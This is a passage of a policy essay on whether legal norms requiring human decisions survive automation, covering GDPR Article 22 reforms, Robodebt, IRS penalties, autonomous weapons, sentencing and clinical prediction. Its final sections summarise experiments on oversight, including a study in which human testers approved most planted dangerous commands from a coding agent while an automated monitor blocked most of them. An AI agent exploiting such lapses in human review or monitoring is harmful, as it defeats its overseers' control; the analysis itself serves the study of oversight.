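The ruling makes it harder for a firm to avoid the law by having an employee sign off on a score. But its test is how strongly the lender relies on the score, not how carefully anyone examined the case.

German lenders used credit scores throughout the 28 years between the directive and the ruling. For most of that time, the ban had little visible effect on a practice it arguably covered. This is some of the best legal evidence that a rule requiring a human decision can stay in law with little effect. The same history also shows an advantage of written rules, since a single applicant and a court can revive them decades later. Lenders and bureaus can still rely on the exceptions, so the ruling did not end credit scoring.

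### Britain replaces its ban

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

Under the old rules, an organisation needed the person's explicit consent, a contract that made the decision necessary, or specific authorisation in law to automate a significant decision. It can now use other legal grounds, as the law firm Travers Smith explains in *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. The most useful is probably "legitimate interests", which requires the organisation to weigh its own interests against those of the people affected. An employer, for example, could use this ground to have software reject job applicants. Tighter limits remain where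 a decision uses sensitive data, such as health records in insurance underwriting.

Organisations must still tell people about an automated decision, let them make representations, offer meaningful human intervention and allow them to contest the result. Under these safeguards, a human gets involved after the decision instead of before it, and mostly when somebody complains. The Google Shopping appeals suggest that complaints may be rare.

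A decision counts as solely automated under the new law if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not fully define this phrase. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, and a minister can specify by regulation which kinds of case do or do not qualify. A minister could therefore make a cursory check count as meaningful involvement, though Parliament would have to approve the regulation.

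Travers Smith distinguishes a reviewer who has discretion to change the outcome from one who rubber-stamps it. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), similarly required in its earlier AI guidance that reviewers weigh the system's recommendation, consider other factors and be able to go against the recommendation. The ICO consulted on new guidance for the reform from 31 March to 29 May 2026. Erskine-Fox sums up the regulator's approach as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

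The British reform repealed the old rules openly, so it counts against the claim that norms of human authority disappear unnoticed. The government said the rules were too complex and held back innovation, Parliament passed the Act in 2025, and opponents knew which clause to attack. According to Travers Smith, the start date came with little warning, but by then the Act had been public for more than seven months.

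### The EU considers a smaller change

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed to amend Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the proposed wording. The article would list the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The three exceptions would stay, but the one for contracts would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

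A reasonable argument supports that clause. If "necessary" meant that no human could make the decision, the contract exception would hardly ever apply, since people approved loans and hired staff long before computers existed. The data protection authorities had already accepted a looser reading in their guidance, using the example of a firm that receives tens of thousands of job applications and may have no practical way to find suitable candidates without automated sifting. On this reading, whether automation is legal depends partly on workload. As applications multiply, the same wording permits more automated decisions, much as in policy drift.

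EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected in its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the proposal would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. It also argued that the new contract clause would greatly widen firms' discretion. The first change could matter even though the list of exceptions would be almost the same, because courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and the SCHUFA ruling relied on treating Article 22 as a prohibition.

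According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the February draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the change by deleting both the new Article 22 and recital 38, which explains it. Part of the change returned in April. The new compromise kept the prohibition in the article itself, but recital 38 now stated that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if automation is not the only way to take it, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that in May the drafters added to the recital a reminder that people have a right not to be subject to automated processing except under certain conditions.

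EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. It probably keeps the April arrangement, which leaves the prohibition intact and puts the looser reading in the recital. The GDPR revisions that the Council described in June, in *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), concerned other matters, such as pseudonymised and biometric data. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that a later amendment to the GDPR part called for a study of the burden on small companies. White's summary of the agreement, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, lists changes on AI training and cookies but none on automated decisions.

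Recitals guide courts but do not bind them. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which favours reform, complained in June that much of what remained of the Commission's plan had moved into recitals and regulators' guidance. For someone worried about erosion, this technique has a different drawback, which is that Article 22 would read as it did in 2018 while firms gained a better argument for automating decisions that people could still make.

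None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position and that the European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February 2027. Negotiations can begin only after that. According to Rijo, members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments.

### Exceptions that grow without a new vote

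Some laws let automation spread without any change to the general rule that a human must decide. In 1998, the US Congress barred the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, from imposing a penalty unless the immediate supervisor of the employee proposing it, or a more senior official, had personally approved it in writing. Legislators wanted to stop agents from threatening penalties as a bargaining chip. They exempted a few standard penalties, such as those for late filing, and any other penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means".

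The exemption looks less harmless when it covers penalties that involve more than simple arithmetic. In 2019, the US Tax Court applied it in *Walquist v. Commissioner* to a penalty for substantially understating tax. An IRS program had handled a couple's case and issued the notices without any employee taking part, so the penalty didn't need a supervisor's approval. If an agent had proposed the same penalty, a supervisor would have had to sign it.

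This comes close to a norm losing its effect while staying formally in force. The exemption can cover more cases as the IRS automates more of its work, even if Congress never changes the wording, so habituation is not needed to explain the shift. However, under Treasury rules issued in December 2024, a penalty stops counting as automatic if the taxpayer challenges it and an IRS employee considers the reply before the agency imposes it.

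Other laws treat a computer's output as an official's decision. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. In Australia, the Secretary of the social security department may arrange for computer programs to make decisions, which the law treats as the Secretary's own. Without such provisions, people might not know whether they could appeal against a computer's decision, because statutes usually give powers to a named office-holder.

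In 2014, the Australian tax office sent a Mr Pintarich a letter, produced from a template, that appeared to let him settle his debt, including interest, for a lump sum. He paid, and the office then asked for the interest. In 2018, a majority of the Full Federal Court held that the office had never decided to waive it, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching that decision. The dissenting judge, Duncan Kerr, thought the law would have to adapt as machines took over such decisions. The majority's ruling upheld the norm that a person must make the decision, but it left a taxpayer who had relied on an official letter owing the interest.

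Laws that deem a computer's decision to be an official's also make delegation harder to see. The legal record still shows a decision by the Secretary, whether or not an official read the file. The laws were public, but few people outside government read the administrative sections of a social security act.

Germany set clearer limits. Since 2017, its general law on administrative procedure has allowed fully automated decisions only if another law permits them and they involve no discretion or judgment. Tax offices can issue fully automated assessments when no part of a case needs an official's attention. If they use software to identify the cases that do, they must also select enough cases at random for officials to examine in full. Even a system with a clean record needs such checks, because they can reveal errors the software does not flag. Germany's social security law is more permissive.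 It allows full automation whenever there is no reason for an official to handle the case, and it does not expressly exclude discretionary decisions.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the harm an automated system can do when it takes over a check people used to make. The government approved the scheme in 2015 to recover overpaid benefits and expanded it in 2016. Software compared the income people had reported each fortnight with annual figures from the tax office. When the two did not match, the system sent the person a request to explain the difference. If the person did not reply, or could not find payslips that were sometimes years old, the system spread their annual income evenly across the year and calculated a debt.

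Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she claimed benefits. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights, so the system would count A$1,000 of unreported income in every fortnight of unemployment and calculate that she owed money.

Before the scheme, compliance officers had examined such mismatches and could ask employers for records. They had also sometimes used averages, and ministers later defended averaging as a long-standing practice. The earlier use made the scheme look like an extension of normal work, but the government was now using averages on a huge scale and making far less effort to find better evidence.

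The scheme was unlawful because benefits were legally calculated by the fortnight, and an average does not prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The provision that treated a computer's decision as the Secretary's could not create a debt that the person did not owe. The government had legal authority to use computers, but not to substitute an assumption for the evidence that officers used to gather.

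Officials had several warnings. Lawyers in the social services department advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation, but the proposal that went to cabinet the next year left out this advice. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside debts that relied on averages. The government neither appealed against these rulings nor changed the scheme, and the tribunal did not publish them. This resembles Vaughan's structural secrecy, except that the later inquiry found that some people involved in Robodebt had deliberately withheld information.

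In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had raised against Deanna Amato was unlawful. In May 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million on 470,000 debts. A royal commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes concluded in 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Robodebt is poor evidence for habituation, because the government made a large change quickly to save money, and people protested within months of the expansion. It is better evidence that a legal requirement can fail for years without being repealed, even when those in charge have been told about the problem. The law did eventually work, because the old standard of proof was still in force and Amato could win under it.

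### Laws that put a person back

Lawmakers have also added requirements for human decisions. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine), disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. If a remote biometric system identifies someone, for example from a camera image, nobody may act on the match until two qualified people have separately confirmed it. Governments can lift this last requirement for some police and border work.

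The requirement demands more than a signature, but it covers only what an overseer is able to do. A firm could give its staff every tool on the list but too little time to use them. The AI Act also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but this helps only if regulators enforce it.

The EU has strengthened the norm in law but postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply to firms from August 2026. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the Council gave final approval to a package of changes to the Act in June, and *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the new deadlines have been in force since July.

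California went further for a narrower class of decisions. Since January 2025, health insurers there may not let an AI tool deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another qualified health professional may make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. State law already reserved such denials for qualified professionals, and legislators restated the rule because they thought AI threatened it.

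A 2023 ProPublica report shows why the extra detail matters. According to the report, doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours in total. Cigna disputed the report and said the process sped up payment for routine tests. If the figures are right, doctors were still signing the denials, but their approval had become nominal. California's law sets no minimum time for a review, but a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim cannot have considered the patient's medical history, and a court could reach that conclusion.

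### Can administrative law absorb automation?

Some scholars of American administrative law think that its principles can survive automation largely unchanged. A US agency that fines a company for storing food at too high a temperature has to show that its thermometer is accurate, but does not have to explain how it works. Similarly, an agency could justify an algorithm by stating its purpose, describing the data it uses and showing that its results are at least as good as those of the process it replaces. Courts have never required perfect transparency from human officials either. Automation might even serve the law's aims better, since much of administrative law exists to control the discretion of officials, who can take bribes or get tired of a difficult claimant. On this view, the main loss would be empathy, so agencies should make sure that people can still speak to someone who will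 listen.

The thermometer comparison is persuasive when an agency has tested its system against what the law requires it to measure. Robodebt did not meet that condition, because it relied on average income, which is different from the income the law required officials to assess. Ordinary legal principles were enough to condemn the scheme, as this view would predict. But that took about four years, during which the government pursued hundreds of thousands of people for money that many did not owe.

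The comparison is weaker for decisions that call for judgment. A thermometer has a correct reading, whereas two reasonable officials may disagree about whether a family's circumstances justify an exception. Germany's general rule avoids this difficulty by excluding discretionary decisions from full automation. To automate those decisions, legislatures would first have to turn the judgment into a precise rule. Doing that in public could make the agency more accountable, but officials would lose the freedom to respond to unforeseen cases.

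### Did the law follow practice?

France banned decisions based only on automated profiles in 1978, when few organisations could have made them on a large scale. Later relaxations mostly came after automated decisions were already in use. France allowed public bodies to make algorithmic decisions after a ministry was caught making them, and Britain dropped its general ban when automated recruitment and lending were common. But in California, wide use of algorithms led legislators to tighten the rule. Existing use seems to prompt legislators to revisit the rules without determining whether they relax or tighten them.

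Habituation could still have influenced these votes. Legislators who deal with automated decisions every day may find a ban on them outdated, and the texts cannot show whether they had learned that the systems were reliable or had just got used to them. But in an open repeal, someone had to propose the change and defend it. The repeal also suggests that the norm still had some force. The British government wanted to remove what it saw as unnecessary hurdles, and firms that could safely ignore Article 22 would not have needed Parliament to replace it.

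## Comparison cases: decisions that stayed contested for decades

Officially, people still make the final decision in at least four fields where machines have been able to take over part of it for years: nuclear launches, attacks on human targets, criminal sentencing and medical treatment. These cases suggest that the long presence of automated systems is not enough by itself to end the norm of human authority.

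Some of these cases test habituation better than others. Habituation requires repetition, and nobody has ordered a nuclear strike since 1945, so the fact that humans still control nuclear weapons is weak evidence against habituation. Medicine is a much stronger test because doctors receive computer advice many times a day.

### Nuclear launch

Soviet leaders feared a first strike that would kill them before they could order retaliation. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet designers studied a fully automatic system for retaliating, and the leadership rejected it. Perimeter, the system that entered service in 1985, relied on a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They were to launch command rockets if the leadership had activated the system in a crisis, contact with the leadership had then failed, and sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.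 The rockets would fly across the country, broadcasting launch orders to the missiles below. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

The officers in the bunker had a checklist to follow and little room to weigh the decision. Perimeter differed from the automatic version mainly in that they could have refused.

Recent official statements are firmer than any from the 1980s. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American promise is broader because it also covers the information that reaches the president.

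After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This wording covers far more than nuclear weapons but requires less of the person, since an officer who signs an order without reading it is still "involved". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. On the same day, Trump, Xi and President Putin announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their joint statement set out no steps for managing those risks,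 and mentions no pledge about human control of launches.

The best evidence of effective authority comes from false alarms. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. In November 1979, American officers had similarly dismissed on-screen warnings of a massive Soviet attack, which turned out to come from a training program.

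In both cases people rejected the machine's warning, but they had an unusually good reason to. Suppose the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 in any year, and the warning system raises a false alarm once every ten years. About 99 alarms in 100 will then be false, and an officer who doubts them all will nearly always be right. People learn to trust most automated systems, by contrast, because the outputs are usually correct. Lack of time is probably the greater danger to effective authority here. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a president would have only a few minutes of that to decide, using information that computers had already sorted.

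### Autonomous weapons

The Pentagon directive of November 2012 required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but did not define "appropriate". It did not require a human to approve each attack, although people often describe US policy that way. It defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Senior officials had to review most such weapons before development and again before use, with exceptions for some supervised systems that defend ships and bases.

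The January 2023 revision kept the phrase about human judgment and lengthened the list of exceptions. Supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles from fast attacks no longer needed the senior review, provided they fired only at equipment. The change was small, openly published, and modeled on the previous exceptions.

The policy's key terms are still in dispute. In July, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and that the definitions needed an update. Meanwhile, President Trump directed the military in June to speed up its adoption of AI, according to Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the country's twelfth combatant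 command, according to Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The words "appropriate levels" are loose enough to fit almost any arrangement, so the Pentagon could greatly expand its use of autonomous weapons without changing them.

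Other governments have been trying to write stricter rules. States began discussing these weapons in Geneva in 2014, under the UN convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. In 2023 they told a group of experts to draft elements of an agreement by consensus, "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. The group has worked since 2024 on a draft that its Dutch chair revises between sessions. In September 2025, 42 countries called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch complained that the group's final report understated its progress, but considered the draft good enough to start from.

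The convention's members met to decide in November 2026. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged them to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Midway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots published its count of supporting states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, and the meeting ended on 21 November with a pledge of further talks to develop new rules within two years. A diplomat from a country that wanted a new law called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

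The argument has gone on for twelve years without producing a treaty. Practice has changed in the meantime, and in one area it changed before the argument started. Since 1980, US warships have carried the Phalanx gun, which in automatic mode detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles while sailors supervise. A missile that skims the sea may leave the crew only seconds to respond, and few people have objected to letting a machine shoot at another machine.

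In March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence system in Kuwait mistook a returning British Tornado jet for a missile. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both airmen. The British inquiry noted that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew had formal authority to hold fire, but their training discouraged them from using it.

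Evidence about attacks on people is thinner and more disputed. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, from interviews with six intelligence officers, that the military had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the target was a man, although they believed the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The military denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts examined each target independently. If the officers' account is right, nominal oversight of life-or-death decisions developed within months during a war. Urgency and the number of targets would explain this at least as well as habituation.

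### Criminal sentencing

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The program classified him as high risk. The judge cited that rating and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge a formula the company kept secret and that his scores were based on the record of a group.

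In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use risk scores. Judges may consider the scores but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Each report that includes a score must warn that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have found they treat minority offenders unfairly. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

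The rule is hard to enforce because a judge who relied on a score can give the same reasons as one who ignored it. Loomis's judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. He may well be right, since he also had other information about the offence, including prosecutors' claim that Loomis had driven the car in a shooting, but neither he nor anyone else can check.

Larger samples give a better idea of how far judges follow risk scores. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) examines bail decisions in Kentucky after a 2011 law made risk assessment mandatory. Judges changed how they set bail but released only slightly more defendants, and the effect shrank as they returned to their old habits. With repeated use, these judges followed the scores less, which is the opposite of what the habituation claim predicts.

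Virginia introduced risk scores into some felony sentencing in the early 2000s. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that judges there adjusted their sentences in response to the scores but often departed from them, particularly to be lenient with young defendants. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, but many judges see it as a reason for mercy. The scores produced no detectable fall in imprisonment or reoffending.

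This evidence suggests that judges kept their effective authority, at least in those two states, partly because a criminal sentence serves several purposes and a risk score addresses only one. A judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think a long sentence unjust, whereas a bank that accepts a prediction of default has little else to consider.

### Clinical judgment

Medicine and psychology provide the longest-running case. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions a clinician made by weighing the facts about a person with predictions a clerk made by putting those facts into a fixed formula. The outcomes included success in training, recovery from mental illness and breaches of parole. In all but one study, the formula did about as well as the clinician or better.

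Later research mostly supported him. William Grove and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies and found formulas about 10 per cent more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and the clinician in 6 to 16 per cent. In 1972, a team in Leeds led by Timothy de Dombal had tested a computer on 304 patients with acute abdominal pain. It reached the right diagnosis in 91.8 per cent of cases, compared with 79.6 per cent for the most senior doctor on each case, but hospitals did not hand diagnosis over to computers.

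Meehl gave the best argument for keeping the clinician. A formula may predict correctly that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, because he goes every week, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. The difficulty is that people find too many broken legs. For a yes-or-no prediction, an override is right exactly when the formula was wrong. If a clinician overrides a share f of cases and a share q of those overrides are right, overall accuracy changes by

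f·(2q − 1)

so overriding helps only if more than half of the overrides are right. Take a formula that is right in 70 per cent of cases and a doctor who overrides it in 10 per cent. If she picks those cases at random, only 30 per cent of her overrides will be right, and accuracy will fall by 4 percentage points. If she can spot enough broken legs to be right 60 per cent of the time, it will rise by 2.

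Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of hospital software that warns about dangerous prescriptions and found that doctors dismissed between 49 and 96 per cent of the safety alerts. High override rates, like low ones, don't show whether doctors considered the advice before deciding. Many alerts are trivial, and a doctor who sees dozens a day may click them away unread. If so, she still makes the decision but has stopped examining the advice, and habituation has reduced the software's influence.

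The law has changed little for most medical decisions. Licensing laws still reserve diagnosis and prescribing for qualified people, and California recently restated a similar rule for insurers' denials of care. One exception is IDx-DR, a program that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in 2018. It examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and decides whether the patient should see an eye specialist, and no doctor has to interpret the image first. The agency based its decision on clinical trial results, and the decision was public.

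Meehl's case is also a problem for the favourable account of automation, in which organisations adopt automated decisions when they prove more accurate. If that were so, psychologists and doctors should have handed many of their predictions to formulas decades ago. Accuracy was evidently not enough to persuade them. Lenders automated on evidence no better than Meehl's, probably because a scorecard saved them money on every application. A formula for diagnosis saved a hospital much less, since a doctor still had to examine the patient to obtain the facts the formula needed.

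### Which differences matter?

The table compares these four decisions with three that organisations have largely automated.

| Decision | Stakes of one decision | Who can see the single decision | Identifiable person harmed | Organised professional resistance | Advisory role for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | Extreme | Everyone | Whole populations | Little; governments themselves insist on control | Yes, as a warning system |
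| Attacks with weapons | Life or death | Often only the military | Yes, but often unknown to the public | Mostly from campaigners and other states | Yes, if there is time |
| Criminal sentences | Years of liberty | Anyone in court | Yes | Some, from defence lawyers and civil rights groups | Yes |
| Clinical decisions | Often high | The patient | Yes | Strong | Yes |
| Share trades | Usually low | Almost nobody | Rarely | Strong, and it failed | Limited by speed |
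| Consumer loans | Moderate | The applicant, often without knowing how the lender decided | Yes | Little | Yes |
| Removal of videos | Usually low | The owner | Yes | Little | Yes |

Neither an identifiable victim nor an advisory role for the machine separates the two groups. A refused borrower is as identifiable as a patient, and lenders could have used scores purely as advice, as some did. Still, the advisory role probably helped judges and doctors, because it let hospitals and courts use the machine without reopening the question of who decides.

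Professional resistance protects against automation less than it seems to. Floor traders fought automation and lost, and so did the pilots who wanted a third crew member. Doctors have kept their position with the help of licensing laws, which traders did not have. Judges had little need to organise because they control their own courtrooms.

High stakes and visibility fit the pattern better. Weapons are the partial exception, because attacks have high stakes but low visibility. The most troubling reports of people approving decisions in name only also come from this field, as one would expect if visibility makes reviewers more careful. But this is a single case, and the reports come from wartime, when people have less time for everything.

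The table also leaves out the number and speed of decisions, which may matter more than anything in it. The New York Stock Exchange's specialists were making 40 million keystrokes a day, while a judge may sentence a handful of people. Comparisons within one field are useful here because the profession and much of the law stay the same. Navies let the Phalanx fire without approval when a missile is seconds away, even though a mistake could kill a pilot, because there is no time for a person to decide. Commanders still choose targets that can wait. American regulators let a program decide which diabetics need an eye specialist, a routine question that arises for millions of patients, but left treatment to doctors.

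Four cases are too few to settle which of these features protects a norm. Five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways, and the table has only seven rows. A shared feature could also be a coincidence. If half of all decisions have a given feature, the chance that four decisions picked at random all have it is 1 in 16. With five such features, each independent of the others, the chance that all four decisions share at least one is 28 per cent. The four cases here were chosen because people kept arguing about them, and choosing cases by their outcome causes the problem already described for accidents. A fairer test would be to list the decisions that machines could have taken over by, say, 1990, and then find out what happened to each.

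### Does contest protect the norm or slow its loss?

On the hopeful reading, argument preserves a norm because it makes people restate the rule and justify departures from it. The nuclear powers have become more explicit about human control as AI has improved. The Wisconsin court attached warnings to a tool that judges had been using without them. Support for a weapons treaty has grown with each year of talks. None of this would have happened if people had simply got used to the machines, so the strong habituation claim, that exposure alone is enough to make delegation normal, is wrong.

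The other reading is that opposition only delays the same result. Each settlement delegates a little more to the machine, and the next argument starts from there. The Pentagon's exceptions grew between 2012 and 2023. *Loomis* limited the use of risk scores but also made them legally safe to use, and a warning that appears in every report is easy to skip. Pilots' unions defended the third cockpit seat for more than a decade before they lost it, and an observer in 1975 could have listed three-person cockpit crews among the norms that opposition had protected.

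The length of time these norms have lasted is not enough to decide between the two. Counting from Meehl's book, Perimeter, the 2012 directive and *Loomis*, they have lasted 72, 41, 14 and 10 years, or 137 years in all. By the rule used earlier for clean records, 137 years without a loss are consistent with a yearly chance of loss as high as 3/137, or about 2.2 per cent. At that rate, half of such norms would disappear within about 31 years. The true rate could be higher still, because a norm that had already disappeared would not be on the list.

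Sentencing and medicine favour the hopeful reading, because judges and doctors have continued to change or reject what the machine recommends. The dispute over weapons looks more like delay. The formal argument has continued for twelve years while armed forces have built the systems it concerns, and the published evidence about how carefully people approve targets is poor. Nuclear launch fits either reading, since the decision has never come up. The UN talks should provide some new evidence by late 2028. If contest protects the norm, the new rules should specify what a person has to examine before an attack. Rules that require only "appropriate" human judgment would let armed forces decide how much examination that means.

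## Controlled experiments on trust, vigilance and gradual change

Historians cannot separate the effects of better machines, lower costs and growing familiarity from the historical record alone, but an experimenter can change one of them and hold the others constant. However, people in experiments usually have only an hour or two to get used to a machine and little to lose if it fails.

### Does reliable automation make people stop looking?

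*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment on automation complacency. Forty people flew a computer flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some people, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes.

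After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine had constant reliability caught roughly a third of its failures, compared with about four-fifths for people whose routine kept changing in reliability. Justified trust explains this poorly, because the constant group included people whose routine was always unreliable, and they had good reason to watch it closely.

However, people monitored very well when monitoring was their only task, regardless of how reliable the routine was. The steering and fuel tasks had evidently drawn their attention away, so repetition alone did not cause the lapse. The sessions may also have been too short to show the effect of repetition, since Bainbridge thought people could watch an unchanging display effectively for no more than about half an hour.

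The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that complacency occurs in both novices and experts and that simple practice does not eliminate it.

More recent experiments have studied AI advice instead of cockpit tasks. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022) asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs with the help of an AI system. Recruiters with a better system judged the applications less accurately than those with a worse one, and spent less time on them. Dell'Acqua argues that good advice gives people less reason to make an effort, much as in Aghion and Tirole's model. Saving time this way may be sensible for the recruiter, even though the employer gets worse decisions.

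### The planted command

Anthropic commissioned a much larger experiment on whether people catch dangerous actions by a coding agent, and described it in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, in which they approved or refused commands that the agent proposed in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

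The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to calculate how often each combination of decisions occurred.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

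Auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped six of those. Requiring human approval on top of the automated check would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. On these figures, human review adds very little protection to the automated check, though people who had to approve fewer commands might read each one more carefully.

Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. The testers' decline looks like habituation, which Mitchell and colleagues' idea of approval fatigue would predict.

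The decline may have other explanations. Anthropic did not report whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared. If everyone saw it after about the same length of time, the testers who had already answered 50 requests would mostly be people who click quickly, and they might have missed it at any point. It was also reasonable for testers to read a little less carefully after 50 harmless requests, which by the 3/n rule put an upper bound of about 6 per cent on the share that are dangerous. That hardly justifies approving a command whose danger was plain from its text, but it may explain part of the decline.

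The stakes were also low because the code did not belong to the testers, who might have been more careful with their own files. Anthropic sells the product and benefits if customers let it run longer without interruption. It also did not report how often auto mode blocked harmless commands in this experiment, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent. Still, even if real stakes had tripled the testers' success rate to about 41 per cent, it would have been less than half of auto mode's.

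### Do people start out averse to algorithms?

Experiments on forecasting have found, roughly, that people accept delegation at first and object to it after experience. The idea that delegation becomes normal through habituation assumes the opposite.

In the first of five studies in *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to predict how well business students had done, using the students' application data. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Some participants saw how well the model had predicted the results of 15 students, some saw how well they had predicted themselves, some saw both, and some saw neither. They then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay.

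People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than they were. In another task, which involved ranking US states by airline passengers, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, yet seeing it perform still made them less likely to choose it. Across the five studies, 83 per cent of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better.

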